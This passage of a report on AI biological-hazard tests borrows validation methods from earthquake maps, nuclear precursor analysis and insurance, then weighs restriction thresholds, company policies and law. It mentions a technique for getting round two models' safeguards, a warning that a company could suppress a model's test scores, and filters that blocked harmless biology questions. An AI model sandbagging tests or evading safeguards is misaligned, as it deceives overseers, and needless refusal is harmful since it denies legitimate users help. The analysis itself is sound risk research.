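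A second panel is most useful if its members have a different background from the first. Test makers could ask police investigators, laboratory technicians and historians of weapons programmes to list the steps at which attackers fail, before showing them any test questions. If they independently named troubleshooting, that would be much better evidence than approval from more virologists. Williams and colleagues recruited fairly widely for their survey, from leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks, but they asked participants what certain test results would imply about risk, not whether the test covered the right steps.

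In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this among the methods it has worked on, though not specifically for biological risk. The method would suit the dispute over tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent could choose a harmless laboratory procedure that both consider a fair test, then each predict how many novices would complete it with AI.

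Outside auditors could check secret questions without publishing them. They would draw a random sample, work out the answers themselves, compare them with the official key and report only the error rate. If they checked 60 questions and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong answers would be about 5%, by the rule of three. To judge whether the questions concern the right step, they would also need evidence from outside the test, such as records of where novices got stuck in laboratory trials.

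## How do other fields test models of rare catastrophes?

Seismologists, nuclear engineers and insurers also depend on models of events that happen too rarely for the models to be tested directly. Over several decades they have developed indirect tests, some of which could work for AI hazards.

### Earthquake hazard maps

Engineers use hazard maps to decide how much shaking a building must withstand. The usual method of making them is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). For each site, an analyst lists the possible earthquakes, estimates how often each occurs, and uses a ground-motion equation to estimate the chance that it would shake the site harder than a chosen level *a*. The yearly rate of shaking above that level is

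λ(*a*) = Σ *ν*ᵢ × P(shaking above *a*, if earthquake *i* occurs)

where *ν*ᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquake *i*. Suppose that a site lies near two faults. One produces a moderate earthquake once a century on average, with an 11% chance of exceeding the level. The other produces a large earthquake once in 1,000 years, which is certain to exceed it. The total rate is 0.01 × 0.11 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.0021 a year, which is once in about 475 years. This average interval is called the return period.

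Checking such a forecast at one site would take far too long. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* contrasts it with rain forecasts for Kansas City, where it rains often enough to show that the National Weather Service's probabilities were fairly accurate and that a local television station predicted rain too often. Seismometers, however, have recorded shaking for only about a century, according to Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*.

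Seismologists therefore trade space for time, by checking many sites over a short period instead of one site over a long period. According to *How well should probabilistic seismic hazard maps work?*, the share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level should depend on the length of the observations, *t*, and the return period, *T*:

*p* = 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

The table applies this formula to 50 years of records and a map with a 475-year return period.

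| | If the map is right | If such shaking is twice as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of times at one site | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that one site exceeds the level | 10% | 19% |
| Expected number of times across 1,000 sites | 105 | 211 |
| Sites out of 1,000 that exceed it at least once | 100 | 190 |

Data from one site could hardly distinguish the two cases. If 1,000 sites were independent, the number exceeding the level would usually vary by chance by no more than about 19 either way, so the difference between 100 and 190 would be decisive.

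However, one earthquake shakes many sites at once, so their results are correlated. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two sites, *n* sites carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is only 0.1, 1,000 sites are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The standard deviation of the count rises from 9 to 95, so a count of 190 would not be surprising even if the map were right.

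### What the map tests found

Ward (1995), in *Area-Based Tests of Long-Term Seismic Hazard Predictions*, compared predicted hazard with 150 years of earthquakes across an area. The two agreed within 95% confidence bounds for models that left out earthquakes below magnitude 5.5 to 6, roughly the limit of the catalogue. There were too few recordings of actual shaking, so Ward calculated the shaking from the catalogue with standard equations. Hazard models use similar equations, so an error in them could affect both the prediction and the "observation". Experts' shared beliefs can likewise affect both a hazard test and the ratings used to check it.

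Later tests used evidence of actual shaking. *Development of Tests for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Models* (Stirling, Field and colleagues, 2004) found that New Zealand's national model slightly overestimated the historical hazard at about 30 towns and cities. In *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions*, Mak and Schorlemmer compared four versions of the official US maps with shaking since 2000, most of which happened after the maps were finished. The central and eastern United States has almost no instrumental records, so they used reports of how strongly people felt each earthquake, after checking that such reports gave results comparable to those from instruments.

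An earthquake hazard map can pass a test of its average accuracy without showing where the danger is. Tasan, Beauval and colleagues (2014) describe a Japanese study that compared the national map's average probability of exceeding a given level of shaking with the share of recording stations where shaking had exceeded that level. But if half of 1,000 sites have a 19% risk and the other half 1%, a map that shows 10% everywhere also correctly predicts 100 exceedances. Innovations Report's *Babe Ruth and earthquake hazard maps* describes a study in which a uniform map of Japan and a randomly shuffled one both outperformed the published map by the most commonly used measure. A set of hazard tests for AI could likewise get the average danger right without showing which models are dangerous.

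Researchers can also make a test harder to pass by luck or hindsight. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which started in California in 2007, has forecasters submit their models before the earthquakes used to test them happen. According to *Preface to the Focus Section*, CSEP uses fixed statistical tests and authoritative data, so forecasters cannot choose a favourable measure afterwards. By 2018 it was evaluating more than 400 models and versions at four centres. A review from that year, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, reports that the results, some of them surprising, have informed operational forecasts and hazard models. But CSEP had tested hazard models only in pilot studies, and a good forecast of where earthquakes will happen can still lead to a poor hazard map if the ground-motion equation is wrong.

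### Rocks that have not fallen

Some natural formations preserve evidence from much longer periods. If a boulder balanced on a narrow base is still standing, no earthquake has shaken the ground hard enough to topple it while it has been there. Geologists estimate how long the boulder has stood and model the force needed to overturn it.

Eos reports that some balanced rocks on California's central coast have been in place for at least 20,000 years. If shaking strong enough to topple such a rock occurred once every 5,000 years on average, the rock would have had only a 1.8% chance of surviving for 20,000 years. If it occurred once every 10,000 years, the chance would be 14%. *Earthquake hazard uncertainties improved using precariously balanced rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of evidence to reduce the uncertainty in hazard estimates for the area by 49%. It also lowered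 the average estimate for a once-in-10,000-years event by 27%, according to PreventionWeb.

*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California* used 20 balanced rocks that had stood for about 1,000 to 50,000 years. Imperial College London quotes a researcher as concluding that balanced rocks "overturn the hazard model" for the part of the San Andreas fault nearest Los Angeles.

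A standing rock can show that a map overstates the hazard, but not that it understates it. Beauval et al. (2008) also pointed out that the technique constrains the maximum possible shaking but doesn't address how often weaker shaking occurs. Later researchers partly addressed this by calculating each rock's probability of toppling at different levels of shaking. The evidence also has a selection effect, because geologists can only date rocks that still stand.

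### Bad maps or bad luck?

The earthquakes in Wenchuan, China (2008), Haiti (2010) and Tohoku, Japan (2011) all struck areas that hazard maps had rated as less hazardous than areas nearby (Stein, *Bad Maps or Bad Luck*). Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, treat such cases as failures of the maps. Defenders of the maps reply that a probabilistic map allows for rare events, so some places will inevitably shake harder than the map shows.

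The arithmetic partly supports the defenders. *How well should probabilistic seismic hazard maps work?* concludes that shaking in large earthquakes should typically be stronger than the maps show. Critics who look only at disaster sites will therefore find many apparent failures even if every map is right. Choosing which earthquakes to examine can create the same bias. Suppose that areas mapped as low hazard produce a quarter of all large earthquakes. Among 20 large earthquakes, we would expect five to strike such areas, and critics could pick the three most destructive. Those three would look like strong evidence against the maps, because the chance that three randomly chosen large earthquakes all struck low-hazard areas is only 1.6%.

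This reply does not show that the maps are right, because bad maps would produce surprises too. To settle the dispute, both sides must choose a set of sites and a measure before looking at the results. If somebody carries out an attack using an AI model that passed its hazard tests, the same dispute is likely to arise, and one attack would not resolve it.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers can test parts of a catastrophe separately. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree maps what might happen after an initial fault, such as a loss of outside power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply both methods to a commercial nuclear power plant.

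Suppose a reactor loses outside power 0.05 times a year and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, the reactor loses all power 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 times a year, or once in 50,000 years. If a shared fault, such as a flood, also disables both generators one time in 500, the rate rises to once in about 8,300 years. Testing each generator many times could establish the one-in-50 figure without revealing the shared fault. In 2011 a single tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan.

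A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended applying the study's analysis to precursors, the partial failures that could have led to a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a programme to do this in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how the programme works. Plants must report safety failures by law, and analysts select the serious ones. They locate each event on an event tree and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, leading to core damage.

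The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the gravest precursors, including these:

| Plant and date | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled safety systems | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A pressure-relief valve stuck open | 0.1% |
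| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | Faulty instruments wrongly showed enough water in a steam generator, which boiled dry | 30% |

The Davis-Besse event shows why precursors are useful. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island. The first event had already shown the sequence of failures, although nobody could have predicted from it which plant would have the accident.

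The first report examined about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. These implied 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). For 1980–81 the figure was 0.16, about 14 times lower. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection, but warns against reading long-term trends from the programme's reports because its methods and selection rules kept changing.

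A few events can account for most of the estimated risk. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors in 2015–2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the estimated risk. A count of incidents would therefore be a poor measure of risk, and missing one serious event could badly distort the estimate.

The accident record provides a rough check. US commercial reactors have accumulated about 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without core damage. If the rate implied by the 1970s precursors had continued, the expected number of accidents would have been about ten, and the chance of none about 1 in 30,000. At the 1980–81 rate of 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of none would have been 49%. The record therefore rules out the 1970s rate for the period since 1980, but it cannot distinguish the 1980–81 rate from one a tenth as high.

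Precursor analysis can also test the event trees. Sattison says that if a noteworthy event does not fit on them, the risk model may be inadequate. This check is more useful than the estimated probabilities because those come partly from the same model. AI companies could apply the same check to misuse cases. If most serious cases involved steps that appear in no company's threat model, the threat models would need revising, regardless of the scores on tests built from them.

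### Nuclear war

Models of nuclear war have far less evidence behind them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review that the US Congress requested, found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence". Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only wartime uses of nuclear weapons, and they offer limited information about modern conflicts.

Analysts can still test some components of these models. Armed forces fire missiles with inert payloads to measure the missiles' reliability, and border agencies measure how often a detector registers radioactive material. The National Academies committee calls evidence from similar situations surrogate data, and says analysts must account for the differences from the real case. AI laboratory trials that use harmless viruses take the same approach.

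Past near misses and false alarms can reveal weaknesses, but governments may since have corrected some of them, and other countries may have changed their systems too. Incidents are also hard to count. The Global Terrorism Database lists 13 events involving radiological weapons, but one person caused ten of them by mailing radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days. An analyst who treated the 13 as independent would greatly overestimate how much evidence they provide.

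Neither the National Academies nor an earlier group of researchers found a single method that could determine the overall risk. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concluded that case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex-systems theory could each give limited insight into the failure of nuclear deterrence. The National Academies committee considered risk analysis more useful for narrower questions and for comparing options. An analyst might be able to show that one safeguard reduces risk more than another without knowing the total risk. The comparison is more reliable because an error that affects both options equally, such as a wrong estimate of how many people want to attack, cancels out when the analyst divides one risk by the other.

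### Terrorism insurance

Insurers started using commercial terrorism models after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when past claims were a poor guide to future losses. For a typical model, specialists in security and intelligence estimate how often attacks will occur and which weapons and targets attackers prefer. Modellers use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to adjust those estimates for security measures. The model then simulates thousands of attacks and calculates the deaths, injuries and property damage from each, which gives an insurer the probability that its losses will exceed any given amount.

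Game theory can account for how attackers respond to defenses. In a hypothetical example, an attacker can choose between target A, where a success would cause $100 million of damage, and target B, where it would cause $60 million. The attacker has a 50% chance of success at either and prefers the higher expected damage, so chooses A ($50 million against $30 million). If guards at A then reduce the chance of success there to 20%, the attacker switches to B, and expected damage falls to $30 million. A model that assumed the attacker would still choose A would predict a fall to $20 million.

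Modellers can check the simulated damage from a bomb against past explosions and engineering tests. They have much less evidence about how often large attacks happen or which targets attackers choose. If no attack occurs at a heavily guarded building, the guards may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have wanted to attack it. Game theory does not remove this uncertainty, because its answers depend on assumptions about what attackers want and know. It is more useful for predicting which way attackers will move when defences change than for estimating how many attackers there are.

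The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced similar problems in its first national assessment of bioterrorism risk, completed in 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models with "fidelity far exceeding existing data". One of its main criticisms was that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who would respond to what defenders did. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS said it valued the review and would take up whatever was credible and substantiated.

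These faults are separate, so correcting the arithmetic would not have fixed a model that assumed terrorists had fixed habits. Adding detail could have made things worse by making guesses look like measurements. Seismologists distinguish verification (whether analysts built the model correctly) from validation (whether they built the correct model), and the same distinction applies here. An outside reviewer can verify an AI risk model by checking its code and calculations, but that does not validate its assumptions about attackers.

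### Weighting experts by their scores

All of these fields use expert judgement where data run out. Roger Cooke's "Classical Model" tests experts before relying on their judgement. Along with the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, the experts answer calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). For each question, an expert usually gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

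Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the two scores used to weight experts. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy, which is whether the true values fall within an expert's ranges as often as they should. If only six of ten true values fall within an expert's 90% ranges, the score will be low, because an accurate expert would capture six or fewer only 1.3% of the time. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could capture every true value by giving uselessly wide ones. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and it can assign zero weight to experts whose accuracy is too low.

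Analysts used the method in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and that weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the data had grown to 49 studies, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to calibration questions.

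That is about 13 answers per expert, a small sample for measuring accuracy. Researchers also rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they usually test the method by using some calibration questions to weight the experts and the rest to check those weights. As with the Active Site forecasts, success on such questions does not show that experts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

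For AI hazards, calibration questions could cover the results of laboratory trials, the share of test orders that pass DNA screening, or the time attackers take to adopt a new model. Cooke's method would probably improve estimates of the technical steps in an attack. It would help less with estimates of the number of attackers, because few questions about them have known answers.

### What carries over to AI hazards

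| Technique | What makes it work elsewhere | Use for AI hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | Engineers know how the parts connect | Useful for listing the steps of an attack and the failures that safeguards share |
| Precursor analysis | Plants must report failures by law | Useful if companies report misuse in a standard form |
| Prospective testing | Outcomes arrive regularly | Useful for laboratory trials and cyberattacks |
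| Cooke's weights | Related questions have known answers | Useful for technical steps, weak on attackers' intentions |
| Loss simulation | Analysts can test the physical effects | Useful for the harm from an attack, not its probability |
| Pooling across sites | The forecast concerns each site, and sites are partly independent | Little use for the worldwide attack rate |
| Long physical records | Faults change slowly | No equivalent |
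| Fixed failure rates | Machines do not respond to defences | Misleading for attackers |

Precursor analysis would require AI companies to change their practices the most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute". AI companies mostly choose which misuse cases to publish. They also lack the failure rates needed to calculate how close a blocked plot came to success. They could start by recording which steps the plotters had completed and which safeguards remained in each case.

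Pooling data across countries would not improve the estimate of the overall attack rate. Dividing the world into 200 countries turns three years without an attack into 600 country-years, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.005 attacks per country per year. Across 200 countries, that is one attack a year worldwide, the same bound that the three years gave without pooling. Countries are also not independent, since people everywhere use the same few models, and a new way around one model's safeguards could spread within days.

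Pooling could work for more common outcomes. For example, researchers could use a hazard proxy to predict how much a model would help novices with each of 50 harmless laboratory tasks. If sharing the same model and laboratories gave the results a correlation of 0.1, the 50 tasks would provide about as much information as eight independent ones, which would still be a much better test than a single task.

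A more basic limit is that attackers adapt. Suppose there are three routes to an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and a new model raises one of them to 10%. If attackers kept choosing at random, their average chance would rise to 4%. If they recognised and chose the best route, it would rise to 10%. A forecast based on past choices would then be too low, even if researchers had measured each route perfectly. Safeguards can cause a similar shift, as when filters pushed the influenza researcher in Anthropic's records onto weaker models. A hazard proxy may therefore lose accuracy because developers act on its results, whereas an earthquake hazard map can stay accurate because strengthening buildings doesn't change where earthquakes occur.

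Changes in technology limit all methods that rely on past frequencies. The National Academies committee notes that statistical data are valid only if the system has not changed. Even seismologists have this problem, because human activity has increased earthquakes in parts of the central and eastern United States. It is worse for AI because developers release new models every few months. A testing centre like CSEP's could require developers to register predictions about each model before release, such as its effect in a laboratory trial or on the speed of cyberattacks, and score them within a year. Scores from many models could show whether a proxy stays accurate as the technology changes, which a single successful trial cannot do.

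## Must a proxy be validated before it governs a release?

Scoring a hazard proxy's predictions across many models would take years, but developers and regulators have to decide now how much weight to give tests whose predictive validity is unknown.

### The dispute over evidence

In 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available science did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They asked policymakers to work towards precise threat models and well-controlled experiments, and not to mandate assessments that "lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". Requiring such an assessment could hold back harmless models or officially clear a dangerous one. Trials have since shown that AI helps people with written biology tasks, so the review's conclusion about the risk is out of date, but its argument about mandates still applies.

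SecureBio replies that waiting for better evidence has drawbacks too. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models, laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. A good laboratory trial costs millions of dollars, and evidence in the last tier is available only after harm has happened or nearly happened. SecureBio compares model tests to test-tube experiments in drug development, which are much cheaper than clinical trials. It argues that critics who dismiss such tests demand better evidence than the field can produce at the current pace of releases.

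This ranking helps people choose between kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show how informative a particular test is. A second-tier test may still provide almost no information about danger.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are unprecedented or hard to measure. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history shows that people can abuse such calls, but they could still be justified for AI.

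For their main proposal, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register models, document risk assessments and report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce evidence.

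Others want more evidence before adding new regulation. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". They also quote Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that Newsom also said "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he commissioned after the veto, recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited.

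These positions are closer than they appear. Stephen Casper co-wrote both *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and the review by Peppin and colleagues, and the two papers are compatible if governments require developers to publish their tests and methods without requiring any particular score. It is harder to decide whether a developer should restrict a model because of a score that might mean little.

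### When to restrict

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *R* the cost of restricting a harmless model, and *M* the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, a developer should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A developer who is 98% sure that a model is harmless should therefore still restrict it.

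The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If needless safeguards cost $1 billion a year and the harm is $100 billion a year, Righetti's central estimate for his scenario, the threshold is 1%. His low estimate of the harm gives 9%, and his high estimate gives 0.1%. The formula assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half, the 1% threshold would rise to about 2%.

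Some critics reject such probabilities altogether. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because no past data can calibrate the estimate. The same could be said of AI-enabled bioweapons. However, a developer still has to decide whether to release a model. If it accepts that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one, and it releases without safeguards, it is acting as if the probability of danger were below 1%, even if it never states a number. Missing data is a good reason to test that decision against a wide range of probabilities.

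### What a test result adds

A test result should change the decision only by changing *p*, and the size of that change depends on the test's error rates. If a model exceeds the warning line, the developer multiplies the odds of danger, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the share of dangerous models that exceed the line divided by the share of harmless models that do. If the model stays below the line, the multiplier is the share of dangerous models that stay below it divided by the share of harmless models that do.

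The table applies this to four invented tests. The fourth and fifth columns assume the developer starts with a 2% estimate of danger. The last column gives the range of starting estimates for which the test result would determine whether the developer restricts the model, given a 1% threshold.

| Test | Dangerous models above the line | Harmless models above the line | Danger if above | Danger if below | Result matters if the first estimate is |
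|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 28% | 0.11% | 0.05% to 16% |
| Moderate | 80% | 30% | 5.2% | 0.58% | 0.37% to 3.4% |
| Weak | 60% | 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.83% to 1.2% |
| Too easy | 99% | 95% | 2.1% | 0.41% | 0.95% to 4.8% |

With the weak test, a developer who started at 2% would restrict the model whatever the result, so there would be no point in running the test. The test that is too easy resembles the VCT with a warning line of 31%. Leading models now score above that line, so another model doing so adds little information. A strong new model that unexpectedly scored below it would be much more informative.

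Validation would supply the error rates in the second and third columns. Nobody has measured them for any biological hazard proxy, but a test with unknown error rates can still be useful. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a test is the strong one in the table and a 50% chance that its results are coin flips. On average, the test would put 72.5% of dangerous models and 27.5% of harmless ones above the line. A 2% estimate that a model is dangerous would then rise to 5.1% if the model scored above the line and fall to 0.77% if it scored below, so the result would still determine whether to release the model.

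If the developer gave the test only a 10% chance of being the strong one, the estimate would move to 2.4% or 1.7%, and the developer would restrict the model either way. A proxy therefore doesn't need full validation before it influences a release, but the developer needs some reason to think it works. Comparisons of known groups, experiments with filtered training data and laboratory trials can all provide one.

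SecureBio warns that once decisions depend on a score, a company could suppress its model's performance on the test while the underlying capability keeps growing. The test would then miss a larger share of dangerous models, and a validation study done before decisions depended on the score would not show this change.

### What needless restriction costs

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a precautionary filter can affect ordinary users. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes reacted to harmless requests. Many biology questions triggered a switch to a less capable model, including questions from users trying to interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's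 tests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the update left dual-use work such as virology and toxicology blocked. The case against restriction is most serious here, because people who develop vaccines and treatments are among those with the best reasons to ask detailed questions about viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A needless restriction could therefore lead to more deaths in the next epidemic, whether natural or deliberate.

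Better-targeted safeguards can partly make up for a poorly validated test. If an update cut the losses from needless restriction by 85% without letting through additional dangerous requests, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 1% to 0.15%. The developer could then justify the safeguard with much weaker evidence of danger.

This option is mostly unavailable for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot filter requests or ban users after release. Withholding the weights protects against misuse, but it also stops outside researchers from inspecting the model, adapting it or running it on confidential data. In biology, withholding weights would affect much of the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous,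 61.5% were fully open-source.

These figures also weaken the case for withholding one more tool, since an attacker might use a similar public one instead. But a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and earlier precautions may not last. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers later trained it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

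### Can extreme stakes justify any restriction?

If a missed danger does a million times as much harm as a needless restriction, the threshold for restricting a model falls to about a one-in-a-million probability of danger. No existing test could show that a model is below that threshold, so developers would have to restrict every model. The same reasoning might seem to justify closing university virology courses.

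One reply is that *M* should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If an attacker could switch to an equally capable public model, restricting this one would prevent little, however terrible the attack. Restriction can also do extreme harm, for example by slowing vaccine research during a pandemic.

Developers can also choose between measures. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. Compared with doing nothing, a ban that costs $5 billion seems worthwhile, but a filter that costs $100 million and removes 90% of the expected loss is the better choice. The ban would cost $4.9 billion more than the filter and prevent only the remaining $1 billion of expected loss.

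This reply works for large but finite losses, but it does not settle how much weight to give a tiny chance of human extinction. That is a disagreement about values, which no hazard test can resolve.

### What companies do

Companies have generally added safeguards when they could no longer rule out danger, without waiting for proof of it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this reason for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had little evidence from laboratory work. A 2024 pilot with eight participants had found no sign of uplift, and the company called its written trials "imperfect proxies for real-world scenarios". OpenAI reasoned similarly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model,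 Astra.

A company with weaker tests will clear fewer models. Small laboratory trials cannot rule out even a doubling of the success rate, so a company that relies on them will apply safeguards to every strong model. That may be sensible for safeguards that impose little burden, but it would be a poor way to decide which models to ban.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms. Anterola and colleagues quote the wording from the first two, and Anthropic's is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

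| Company and date of policy | Who would get help | What the help would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

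None of these definitions includes a test score. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is also hard to reproduce in a trial, because today's internet contains a lot of AI-generated help. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their leading models as if they had reached those companies' thresholds. The models may have differed in danger, or the companies may have required different amounts of evidence. Outsiders cannot tell which without a shared test with known error rates.

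Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. It requires safeguards for a model with Critical capability even during development. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

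Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The company now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

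This approach avoids tying a release to a score that may mean little, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic plans to seek outside reviews of its risk reports, though its policy requires one only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that "many models already" met its higher threshold, for novel weapons, if one read the wording literally, and that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to cover models that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording excludes other ways a model could help. Without a validated test, neither side can show whether the revision corrected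 a bad definition or introduced a convenient one.

Anthropic has kept its safeguards while becoming less certain in its judgements about this threshold. In June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if released without safeguards. In September it reached its judgement on Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. This fits the decision rule, since a developer can justify inexpensive safeguards without being sure which side of a threshold a model is on.

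### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its consequences. Anterola and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but neither law specifies how accurately a test must predict harm.

Companies wrote their own thresholds with much larger disasters in mind. Anterola and colleagues warn that a limit set for attacks on that scale would miss some dangers that the statutes cover. Developers partly deal with this by keeping their own policies and their legal compliance frameworks in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, notes that the company's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently (OpenAI, 2026).

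Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to run evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (it carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. External validity is the hardest to show. Uuk and colleagues rated none of the loss-of-control findings they reviewed as having reasonable external validity. A regulator could reject almost every hazard proxy or accept almost any, depending on how strictly it read this requirement.

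Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of them law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. An evaluation's false alarms matter much more when the government can use the result to block a model than when the result is only published in a report.

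In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that the US government interrupted the models' release with export controls because of a technique for getting round their safeguards. The models returned by 1 July with a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Officials did not need a validated hazard proxy to see that the technique worked, because testers could try it. But the filter's success against that technique doesn't show how it would perform against others.

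### Different uses need different proof

How valid a proxy must be depends on the cost of the measure it might trigger, and these costs differ widely. The next table uses invented costs to show how much the threshold can vary.

| Decision | Cost if needless, as a share of a missed danger | Act if the probability of danger exceeds | Reasonable evidence about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
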